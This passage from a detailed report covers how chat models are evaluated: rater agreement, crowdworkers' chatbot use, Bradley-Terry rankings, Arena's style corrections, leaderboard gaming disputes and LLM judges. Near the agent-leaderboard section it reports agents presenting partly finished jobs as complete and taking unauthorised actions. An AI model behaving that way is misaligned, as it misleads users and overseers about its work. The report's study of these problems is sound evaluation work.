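| --- | --- | --- |
| Carelessness | People change their ratings when they see the same answer again, even in obvious cases | Shorten the task, add checks, and exclude people by rules fixed in advance |
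| Unclear question | People repeat their ratings but explain the question differently | Rewrite the question, add examples and collect the ratings again |
| Difference in taste | People repeat their ratings, understand the question alike and still differ | Keep every rating, and report the spread and any differences between groups |

Suppose an answer about sharpening a kitchen knife opens with a joke, and half the raters give its tone a 5 while the other half give it a 2. The average of 3.5 would hide the split and wouldn't match any rater's opinion. If raters switch sides a few days later, they may not have been reading closely. If the low scorers explain that they were rating whether a joke suited a safety topic, while the high scorers were rating friendliness, the question needs rewriting. If everyone was rating friendliness and some people just find the joke forced, the disagreement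 is itself a finding, which a developer could use by making jokes optional.

The repeat test, in which raters judge the same items twice, needs some obvious cases because even careful raters change their minds about close ones, as some may have done in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Raters who often judge the same item differently the second time are unlikely to agree much with other raters.

Researchers are partly to blame for careless rating. In the study by Popp and colleagues, participants worked in an office with a supervisor who could answer questions, and some still reported trouble understanding the task. Raters at home have nobody to ask. HUMAINE used a language model to detect one-word messages, copied text and abrupt changes of topic. It warned people as they went along, and the researchers removed anyone who got three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. This method can detect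 people who barely take part in the conversation, but not those who chat normally and then rate carelessly.

Removing raters just because they disagree with the majority would be a mistake. If the disagreement comes from taste, removing them raises kappa only by deleting a minority's opinion. In HUMAINE's data, this could have deleted part of the difference between young and old raters.

### More raters or more answers

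A researcher who can afford 600 ratings could ask 600 people to rate one answer each, or collect 30 ratings of each of 20 answers. To measure a model's average quality, it is better to have more answers. If a different person gives each rating, the uncertainty in the average is

standard error = √(A²/n + R²/(n × k))

where n is the number of answers, k is the number of ratings per answer, A is how much the answers vary in quality, and R is how much people vary in rating the same answer. Take A as 0.5 and R as 1 on a five-point scale:

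| Answers | Ratings per answer | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 1 | 0.046 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.054 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.076 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.119 |

Every row has the same total number of ratings, so the part of the error that comes from raters is the same throughout. The rest comes from testing the model on too few requests, and more raters can't reduce it. A set of 20 requests may happen to be ones the model handles well, however many people rate the answers.

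Single ratings have drawbacks, though. A researcher with one rating per answer can't measure agreement at all, so at least some answers need two or more. Several raters are also necessary when the individual answer matters, for example when a developer wants to find the condescending ones. If ratings by two people correlate at r, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

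If the average correlation between raters (r) is 0.3, the combined score of three raters has a reliability of 0.56, and that of ten has 0.81. Raters who agree only moderately can therefore produce a dependable combined score if there are enough of them and they aren't split into two camps.

The formula for the standard error assumes that every rating comes from a different person. In practice one person often rates several answers, as Surge's evaluators did, and those ratings are related. If each person gives m ratings and any two ratings by the same person correlate at c, the ratings are worth fewer independent ones:

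effective number = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

If 30 people give 20 ratings each and c is 0.2, their 600 ratings provide only as much information as 125 independent ratings. When the same people rate both models, the effect of their strictness largely cancels out of the comparison, but the effect of a personal liking for one model's style doesn't.

Researchers can allow for this by resampling raters instead of individual ratings. A program draws raters at random from the original group, allowing repeats, and includes all the ratings each one gave. It repeats this thousands of times, recalculating the result for each new sample, and the spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

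Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this method to estimate how often Prolific workers get help from ChatGPT. They found such help in 1.00% of 712,930 submissions by 408 people, with an interval of 0.72% to 1.32%. If they had treated the submissions as independent, the interval would have been about 0.98% to 1.02%. The reported interval is 13 times as wide because a few people made most of the assisted submissions. A sample of about 4,200 independent submissions would give an interval of similar width.

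HUMAINE's participants could also take part more than once, and its statistical model has no term for the individual rater. This probably matters little, because the study's 119,890 judgments on five dimensions come from 23,978 comparisons, barely more than one per participant.

### When other researchers repeat an evaluation

High agreement among one set of raters doesn't guarantee that another set would reach the same verdict. ReproHum, a project involving many laboratories, tests this by repeating published evaluations of machine-written text with new raters. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight repetitions of six experiments. Results for five of the experiments range from nearly identical to reversed:

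| What the raters judged | Number of raters | Pairs of systems in the same order as before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How informative summaries were | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Errors in definitions of scientific terms | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 2 | 1 of 1 in one laboratory, 0 of 1 in another |

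Chance alone would put about half the pairs in the same order, so 6 of 15 is no better. In that experiment, the system that scored highest in the original study, with 90 out of 100, came last in the repetition, with 46.

In the readability experiment, new raters scored all three sets of questions between 0.6 and 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale than the original raters had, but the order of the sets stayed the same. A company that required a score of at least 4 would have approved all three sets on the original ratings but only the set written by people on the new ones.

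The experiment on scientific definitions failed more badly. The original two raters agreed that 16% of one system's definitions contained an error, compared with 33% of another's and 67% of a third's. The new pair found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%, so the three systems looked alike. The raters could look terms up on the internet, but they still had to decide how inexact a definition could be before it was wrong. With only two raters, one person's strictness can decide the result.

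The laboratories disagreed on the order of the two systems in the summary experiment. In the laboratory that reversed the order, the systems' average ranks were 1.49 and 1.46, which is practically a tie. With systems this close, the order was always going to be hard to reproduce, and the reversal reflects their similarity more than a fault in the method.

Two attempts to repeat an earlier evaluation of the text generator DExperts also produced different results. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce the original fluency results. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants or their individual responses. In *ReproHum #0927-3*, another team's raters scored DExperts and the systems it was compared with higher than the original raters had.

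ReproHum's organisers first tried to copy every detail of the original studies but gave up because this was unachievable. They now argue that a sound evaluation should withstand minor differences in how researchers run it. That seems right, because a finding that depends on the exact layout of a questionnaire is weak evidence of how users will perceive a model.

The repeated experiments date mostly from 2021 and 2022 and tested much weaker systems than today's. Modern assistants write more alike, so differences between them are probably harder to reproduce. Results are also hard to compare between studies. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed 284 papers that used people to evaluate long machine-written texts and found that the qualities being rated varied widely, even among papers on similar tasks.

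### Raters who use chatbots

Since 2022, researchers have had to ask whether raters' judgments are their own, because a rater can paste two answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) analyzed seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated responses in those from after 2022.

Suspected AI use in online surveys varies greatly by panel. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, with about 50 people on each. They flagged anyone who copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted in every open answer, or admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure represents only four people, so the true rate there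 could easily be as low as 2% or as high as 19%, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

A 2026 study funded by Prolific looked for surveys that chatbots had completed on their own. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. They think even the flagged responses from Mechanical Turk came mostly from older kinds of scripts, because the answers were worse than a chatbot's would be. Xu and Malkin's much higher figure includes people who took the survey themselves and pasted in AI-written answers.

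The study relied on a detector that Prolific had built. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could infiltrate surveys, objected that outsiders can't test the detector and that Prolific has a financial stake in the result. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger. One of them used to advise Prolific. Another, Andrew Gordon, works there, led the study with the detector and is one of HUMAINE's three authors.

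The best evidence on how often people use ChatGPT to complete Prolific studies comes from Sehgal and colleagues. Their 408 participants donated their ChatGPT histories and Prolific records, so the researchers could see what people asked ChatGPT during a study instead of guessing from the text of their answers. About 68% had used it for help at least once, but 5% of the participants accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The researchers detected no increase in this use between December 2022 and February 2026.

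The researchers' 1% estimate could be too low, because most participants also used other AI services that the researchers didn't examine, and because people who cheat a lot may have been less willing to hand over their records. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

If 1% of raters consulted a chatbot, this would do little harm to most comparisons between models. Suppose that people have no preference between two models and that every rater who consults a chatbot votes for the first. The first model's share of the votes would rise from 50% to 50.5%. If 8% of raters consulted a chatbot, the share would rise to 54%, a shift about as large as many real differences between leading models. At 83.7%, the study would mainly measure the chatbot's choices.

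Raters may use AI more often than average in studies that ask them to compare long answers, since Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. About 55% of the AI-assisted submissions involved opinions, preferences or other personal responses, and 53% involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed formats. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended questions, so it would miss a rater who copied a chatbot's scores.

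Researchers can ask participants not to use AI and record when they paste text. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to avoid AI, and none seemed to have used it, but the comparison group had only four suspected cases, so the difference could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but 29% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Questions that people and chatbots tend to answer differently can also help identify AI use. When the survey asked for the shape of a red ball, most people wrote "round" or "circle", while 80% of the suspected AI users described a sphere.

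Payment currently does nothing to discourage workers from using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that had explicitly banned AI and had decided whether to pay, and the researchers paid for all 60. Because a few workers account for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend that panels track each worker's record across studies as well as checking individual answers.

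## Turning judgments into rankings and correcting them

Even honest, careful raters only compare answers in pairs. A leaderboard of 50 models has 1,225 possible pairings, and most visitors judge only a few of them. To turn these comparisons into one score per model, researchers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula published in 1952. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) traces the formula to work by Zermelo in 1929 and describes later versions that allow for ties.

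### From votes to scores

The formula gives each language model a positive strength, π, and assumes that the odds of one model beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A model with strength 3 therefore wins three times for every loss to a model with strength 1. In general,

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Because odds multiply along a chain, researchers can predict contests that never took place. Suppose that voters have compared four invented models in three pairings:

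| Pairing | Votes | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 60 to 40 | 1.5 |
| B against C | 75 to 25 | 3 |
| D against C | 70 to 30 | 2.33 |

If C's strength is 1, then D's is 2.33, B's is 3 and A's is 1.5 × 3, or 4.5. D has the highest win rate, 70%, but it faced only the weakest model. A won 60% of its contests, yet the formula predicts that it would beat D 66% of the time. With more pairings, there is usually no set of strengths that matches all the votes exactly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most likely.

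The prediction about A and D depends on preferences carrying over from one pairing to the next. If voters preferred A to B for its warmth, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, one score per model could not represent their choices. The pairings also have to connect all the models, at least indirectly.

Leaderboards usually report the logarithm of each strength, rescaled to match chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

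### Allowing for ties

The basic formula has no place for a tie. Davidson added one in 1970 by giving the three outcomes weights of π_A, ν√(π_A π_B) and π_B, where ν is a number that reflects how readily people call a tie. Dividing all three by √(π_A π_B) gives the version that Petrova and colleagues used for HUMAINE:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(B wins) = e^−η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

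Here η is A's advantage, which is half the gap between the logarithms of the two strengths. When ν is zero, the formula reduces to the original one. Take an advantage of 0.2, so that e^η is 1.22 and e^−η is 0.82:

| Outcome | ν = 0.24 | ν = 3.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wins | 54% | 21% |
| Tie | 11% | 65% |
| B wins | 36% | 14% |

These two values of ν roughly reproduce HUMAINE's tie rates for the overall winner and for trust, ethics and safety. In both columns, about 60% of the people who pick a winner pick A. Researchers need about 200 non-tied votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 split. Because ties give almost no information about which model is ahead, they would have to collect about 220 votes, including ties, for the overall winner and 570 for trust, ethics and safety. A study with enough votes to rank models on overall preference may therefore have far too few to rank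 them on trust.

Chatbot Arena's 2024 method was simpler and counted each tie as half a win for both models. In the example, A's true lead is about 70 points. Counting ties as half-wins would shrink it to 62 points in the first column and 24 in the second, so a small gap on such a leaderboard can reflect a weak preference or just many ties. When Ameli and colleagues applied Davidson's formula to Arena's data with one ν for all models, its errors for ties exceeded 10%. They got a much better fit by letting ν differ between pairs of models.

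### How Arena collects and counts votes

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project of the research group LMSYS and later became a company, first called LMArena and then Arena. The site reveals the two models' names after a visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the visitor cast it before seeing the names and didn't choose the models.

Some visitors try to get around the blinding by asking a model its name. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that removes these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes. Another filter limits repeats of very common prompts and removes about 10% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also discarded votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

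The site shows new and leading models more often than others, which can distort the scores. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, was more consistent when the numbers were uneven. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to battles that occur often. This stops the most frequently shown models from dominating the calculation, but it doesn't add votes for rarely shown models, and it made the confidence intervals wider.

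Arena now shows this uncertainty as a range of ranks next to each model's position. The best rank in the range is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. A model listed fifth might have a range from second to ninth, so a buyer would have little reason to prefer it to the model listed seventh.

### Correcting for length and formatting

In 2024 the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* tested whether voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers.

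Its method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. In logarithms, the formula predicts each vote from the gap between the two models' scores. LMSYS also included the difference in style between the two answers:

log odds that A wins = x_A − x_B + γ × z

where x is a model's score, z is the style difference and γ is how strongly voters respond to it. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, which LMSYS then rescaled. An extra 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore count for a lot in a 40-token answer and for almost nothing in a 520-token one.

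An invented example shows how the extra term removes the effect. To keep the arithmetic simple, z is 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is:

| Battles | Number | A's wins | A's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's answer longer | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| B's answer longer | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 560 | 56% |

Without the length term, A leads by 42 points. With it, the first row gives x_A − x_B + γ = ln(480/320) = 0.405, and the second gives x_A − x_B − γ = ln(80/120) = −0.405. Both equations hold only if the gap between the models is zero and γ is 0.405. Voters favored the longer answer to the same degree whichever model wrote it, so A led only because it wrote the longer answer more often. This calculation is possible only because A's answer was shorter in 200 of the battles. If it had always been longer, the votes would not have been enough to separate the effect of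 A's quality from the effect of length.

In the real data, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. Those for lists, headers and bold text ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Correcting for all four features changed several models' ranks substantially:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected rank |
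| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

The correction may go too far. A worked explanation makes an answer to a mathematics problem both longer and better, and the formula can't separate the appeal of the extra length from that of the better quality. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it wanted to run randomised trials, in which voters would see the same content at different lengths or with different formatting.

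### Correcting for emotion, position and company

In 2025 Arena extended the correction to emotional expression. It counted emojis and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each model's tone into five levels, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

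Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena thinks this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants a harsh answer. The advantage of a positive tone seems to conflict with the HumT study, in which people tended to choose the less warm answer, but the two studies may have measured quite different things. Arena used a language model to label enthusiasm, while HumT used a score based on GPT-2's word predictions.

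In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, in which two randomly chosen models continue the conversation. When it added these votes to the leaderboards, it found that people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. In May, it corrected for both effects by adding a term for each to its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

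The reason for the company effect is unclear. Models from the same company may write alike, which would make their answers fit better with the earlier conversation. Whatever the reason, the advantage depends on which chat a model joins. The effect of an answer's position on the screen is even more clearly unrelated to what people value in the answer.

### Whether style is a bias or part of quality

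The case for removing the effects of length, formatting and tone from a leaderboard is less obvious, because these are part of the model's output, which the user has to read. LMSYS said that what counts as a distorting factor is partly a matter of interpretation.

The argument for treating style as a bias is that voters may use it to judge qualities they can't check. A long answer with headings looks thorough even if half of it is wrong, and Hosking and colleagues found that raters missed more errors in assertive answers. Style is also easy to change. If a developer can raise a model's rank by training it to add bullet points and emojis, a higher rank doesn't necessarily mean the model has become more capable.

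However, good presentation helps people. Someone following a recipe on a phone benefits from numbered steps, and a frightened patient may take in more from a gentle explanation. A corrected score estimates how voters would choose if the answers were alike in length and layout, but users read the answers as the models wrote them.

Arena has come to a similar view, stating in July 2026 that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do." It mainly worries that an attractive answer can hide errors, so it now offers an optional ranking that measures errors directly. Automated search agents check the factual claims in a sample of battles, and the results count for 25% of the score by default. Across models, human preference and factual accuracy were only weakly positively correlated. Arena concedes in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* that the checks are "very pedantic" and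 may not match what is most useful to people.

The uncorrected ranking suits someone choosing an assistant that people will use with its default style, if those people resemble Arena's voters. The corrected ranking suits a company that will set the assistant's style through its own instructions, or a researcher who wants to track ability without rewarding cosmetic changes. Neither ranking is enough for choosing a medical or legal assistant, because the buyer also needs a separate test of accuracy.

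The same correction may not suit every kind of request either. Surge's evaluators disliked bulleted lists when they wanted to vent, though such lists could help someone compare mortgages. Arena found that style affected votes differently for web search than for ordinary chat, and in August 2025 its search leaderboard went back to showing uncorrected scores by default.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

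None of these corrections helps if the model on the leaderboard isn't the one people can use. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the score on Chatbot Arena belonged to a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Chatbot Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so people could judge the answers themselves, and added the version Meta had actually released. Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy didn't match what it expected from developers, and that it was tightening the policy.

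Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which sets out its rules as of April 2026, addresses part of the problem. A developer that wants a score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested. A developer can still train its public model to please Arena's voters, in which case the leaderboard score is accurate but may overstate how much other people will like the model.

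### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Meta had also tested many versions before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million battles and 243 models. It found 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the month before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March. Developers could see the scores and publish only the best. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had experience of the process and an interest in the result.

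Picking the best of several scores raises the expected result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. If scores vary with a standard deviation of σ, the best of 10 averages about 1.5σ above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2σ above it. The advantage therefore depends on σ, and the two sides disagreed widely about its value.

Singh and colleagues estimated the advantage by simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The first would require a spread (σ) of about 65 and the second about 27. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

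LMArena's figure is plausible if luck is the only source of variation. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high. But developers test versions that really differ, and those differences remain when new votes are collected.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is true and compatible with the researchers' argument. A developer who publishes the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average by luck. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is slightly larger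 than chance would usually produce.

LMArena considers this kind of selection good because it helps developers find their best model. That is fair if the version Arena's voters prefer is also better for other users. But Singh and colleagues point out that developers often have several final candidates that are each better at different tasks. Choosing among them by Arena score favours whatever Arena's voters like, and a competitor that submits only one version has no such choice.

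The second complaint was that some developers received much more data than others. Developers can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models and use them for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily share for a model from the startup Reka was 3.3%.

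LMArena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which it said made up 40.9% of its statistics. The researchers' own numbers give a similar share, 38.6%, when open-weight models are included. The low figure that LMArena disputed covers only models whose developers also share more than the weights. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

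Singh and colleagues tested whether the data helps by training a model on different mixtures. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the trained model. The objection is sound because, although Arena-Hard ranks existing models much as voters do, training can raise a test score without improving what the score used to predict. The experiment does show that the data helps a model with the kind of prompt that Arena's visitors write.

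Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it had officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. But it didn't adopt the researchers' first recommendation, a ban on withdrawing scores. Under the rules of April 2026, developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw them. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to the companies it ranks. In October 2026 it announced an investment that valued it at $3.1 billion.

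### Measuring what users do

By 2026 people were using models for work that is hard to judge in a side-by-side vote. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, may spend an hour building a website. To compare two such websites fairly, a visitor would have to test both. In June Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents, arguing that their tasks were becoming both more varied and more complex. It replaced pairwise votes with five signals from people's ordinary work:

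| Signal | What Arena measured at launch |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was approve or disapprove |
| Praise and complaint | Whether messages of praise outnumbered complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Recovery from errors | How many further commands the agent needed after one failed |
| Invented tools | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist |

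The site assigns a model to each session at random, so no model gets easier tasks on average. For each of five signals, Arena compares a model's results to the average across all models, then averages the five differences. By 13 August, Arena (2026) had data from about 1.8 million sessions. Claude Opus 5 scored 12.2% above the average at $1.78 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.9% above it at $1.38.

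These signals have an advantage over votes because people give them while trying to get something done. However, the last two measure how well the agent works rather than how users perceive it, so the combined score no longer measures preference alone.

The definitions can also reward the wrong behavior. The original steerability score counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent, so a model had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes, and none if it got everything right the first time. Arena changed the rule in September to assess every turn it could judge. In October it made a similar change to the score for errors, which had given no credit to agents that made no errors.

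Users' reactions also can't reveal failures that users don't notice. Arena found that agents sometimes presented a partly finished job as complete, and a user who believes the agent may well click approve. In October, Arena introduced a separate index for such deceptive claims and for actions that the user hadn't authorised.

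## Whether language models can stand in for human raters

Arena can use its visitors' votes and clicks, but most evaluators have to pay for each human judgment, so many use a model judge instead.

### How a model judge works

A program sends the judge a prompt containing the user's request, the answer to assess, an instruction and usually a rubric. The instruction might read:

> How friendly or unfriendly would this answer seem to the person who asked? Use the descriptions below, from 1 (hostile) to 5 (like a close friend). Reply with one number and no explanation.

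The program stores the number and moves on to the next answer. For a pairwise comparison, it sends the model two answers with an instruction to reply "A", "B" or "tie".

Language models can work from the same instructions as human raters. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) gave models the raters' original wording where it was available, plus a line to keep the replies short. Adding examples or asking the models to reason first did not reliably bring their judgments closer to people's.

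Some judges favour an answer because of its position, so the program should show each pair in both orders and record a tie if the winner changes. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, instead collected 32 verdicts on each pair, with the answers in random order, and took the majority.

### The argument for replacing raters

The case for substitution has three premises:

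1. Model judges are cheap and repeatable.
2. Their ratings match people's ratings.
3. A match on past answers carries over to new models and new users.

If all three claims hold, an evaluator can check a judge once and then stop paying raters. The claim about new models and users matters most, because a judge is needed only for answers that people have not yet rated.

### Cost and repeatability

Model judges are cheaper than human raters. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that one human preference judgment costs at least $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its workers. In their own project, having models both write and judge an example cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. Experts cost much more than ordinary raters because they are paid more and take longer.

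Language models also give repeatable judgments, but those judgments can still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost perfectly consistent when they judged the same pairs of answers again. But when the researchers showed every pair in both orders, Qwen chose the answer in one position 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 62% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each position 50% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to that.

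A model judge can also be consistent because it overlooks real differences. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on texts with small edits. They scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the meaning changed. They usually detected when a claim had become broader, but largely missed when it had become more definite. This is a serious weakness when the task is to judge confident wording, which human raters also do badly.

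### Whether judges match people

Norman and colleagues found that good language model judges agreed with human experts on about 85% of comparisons in MT-Bench, but that chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only about 0.48. With no ties and an even split between the two answers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Ties probably explain part of the difference, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

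Newer models have improved much more at recognising correct answers than at predicting preferences. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o from 2024 had a kappa of 0.45 and GPT-5.4 from 2026 had 0.46. On JudgeBench, whose labels mark which answer is objectively correct, the figure rose from 0.31 to 0.61. Preferences may leave less room for improvement because people disagree about them.

A fair test of a language model judge compares how often it agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers for helpfulness. They agreed with each other on 80% of the pairs, and the judge agreed with one of them on 72% and with the other on 76%. With only 50 pairs, the true rate behind the 72% could easily be anywhere from 58% to 83%, so the judge may be as good as a third person or clearly worse.

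Agreement also depends heavily on the task. Bavaresco and colleagues built JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 sets of human judgments, and ran 11 models on it. The results for GPT-4o, the best of them on average, include:

| What the raters judged | Measure | GPT-4o and the human raters | One person and the human raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | kappa | 0.84 | not reported |
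| Recipes | rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries | rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Replies in topical chat | rank correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of conversations | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o matched the group better than a typical person did on recipes, but tended to contradict the group on safety. When a model refused to give a rating, the researchers substituted a random one, which would pull agreement towards zero but can't explain clearly negative agreement. For engagingness, the quality in the collection closest to tone, every model's ratings had consistently low correlations with people's. All the models also matched people better on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is a drawback for evaluating chatbots.

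### Ranking answers and giving the same scores

A language model judge can rank answers in the same order as people do but give them different scores. If people give three answers 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the order is the same but each of the judge's scores is one point too high.

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of agreement in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* They used 1,000 conversations in which someone sought support, each with one human reply and nine from models. Three people with psychiatric training rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, without knowing the source of each. Four model judges did the same. A reply counted as helpful if it was likely to reduce the person's distress, so the experts' helpfulness ratings are predictions rather than the impressions of the people who sought support.

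For helpfulness, GPT-4o's scores averaged 4.54 and the experts' averaged 3.87. The researchers calculated two coefficients:

consistency = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

absolute agreement = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSC − MSE) / n)

Here k is the number of raters, counting the experts together as one and the judge as another, and n is the number of sources of replies. MSR measures how much the sources differ, MSC measures how much the raters' averages differ, and MSE measures the remaining variation. A judge that is always too generous has a high MSC, which lowers absolute agreement but does not affect consistency. In the example with three answers, MSR is 2, MSC is 1.5 and MSE is 0, so consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.67.

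GPT-4o's consistency on helpfulness was 0.80 and its absolute agreement 0.46. These figures fit together. With nine sources, a gap of 0.67 points between the averages makes MSC about 2.01. An MSR of 0.521 and an MSE of 0.058 then give both coefficients:

consistency = 0.463 / 0.579 = 0.80

absolute agreement = 0.463 / (0.579 + 0.434) = 0.46

The consistency of 0.80 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.92, because there were only nine sources. GPT-4o didn't score its own replies, and the published averages are arithmetically consistent only if the nine sources were the other eight models and the human replies. The experts gave the human replies only about 2.6 for helpfulness. These replies account for more than half the variation in the experts' averages, so the coefficient depends heavily on how GPT-4o scored them.

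Both coefficients also compare averages over 1,000 conversations. On a single reply, GPT-4o's score typically differed from the experts' by about a point, or by about 0.8 points after subtracting the average amount by which it scored higher. A developer could use GPT-4o's scores to compare models but not to find individual replies that need fixing.

All four judges were generous, and usually more so about empathy than helpfulness:

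| Judge | Helpfulness: consistency | Helpfulness: absolute agreement | Helpfulness: points above experts | Empathy: consistency | Empathy: absolute agreement | Empathy: points above experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
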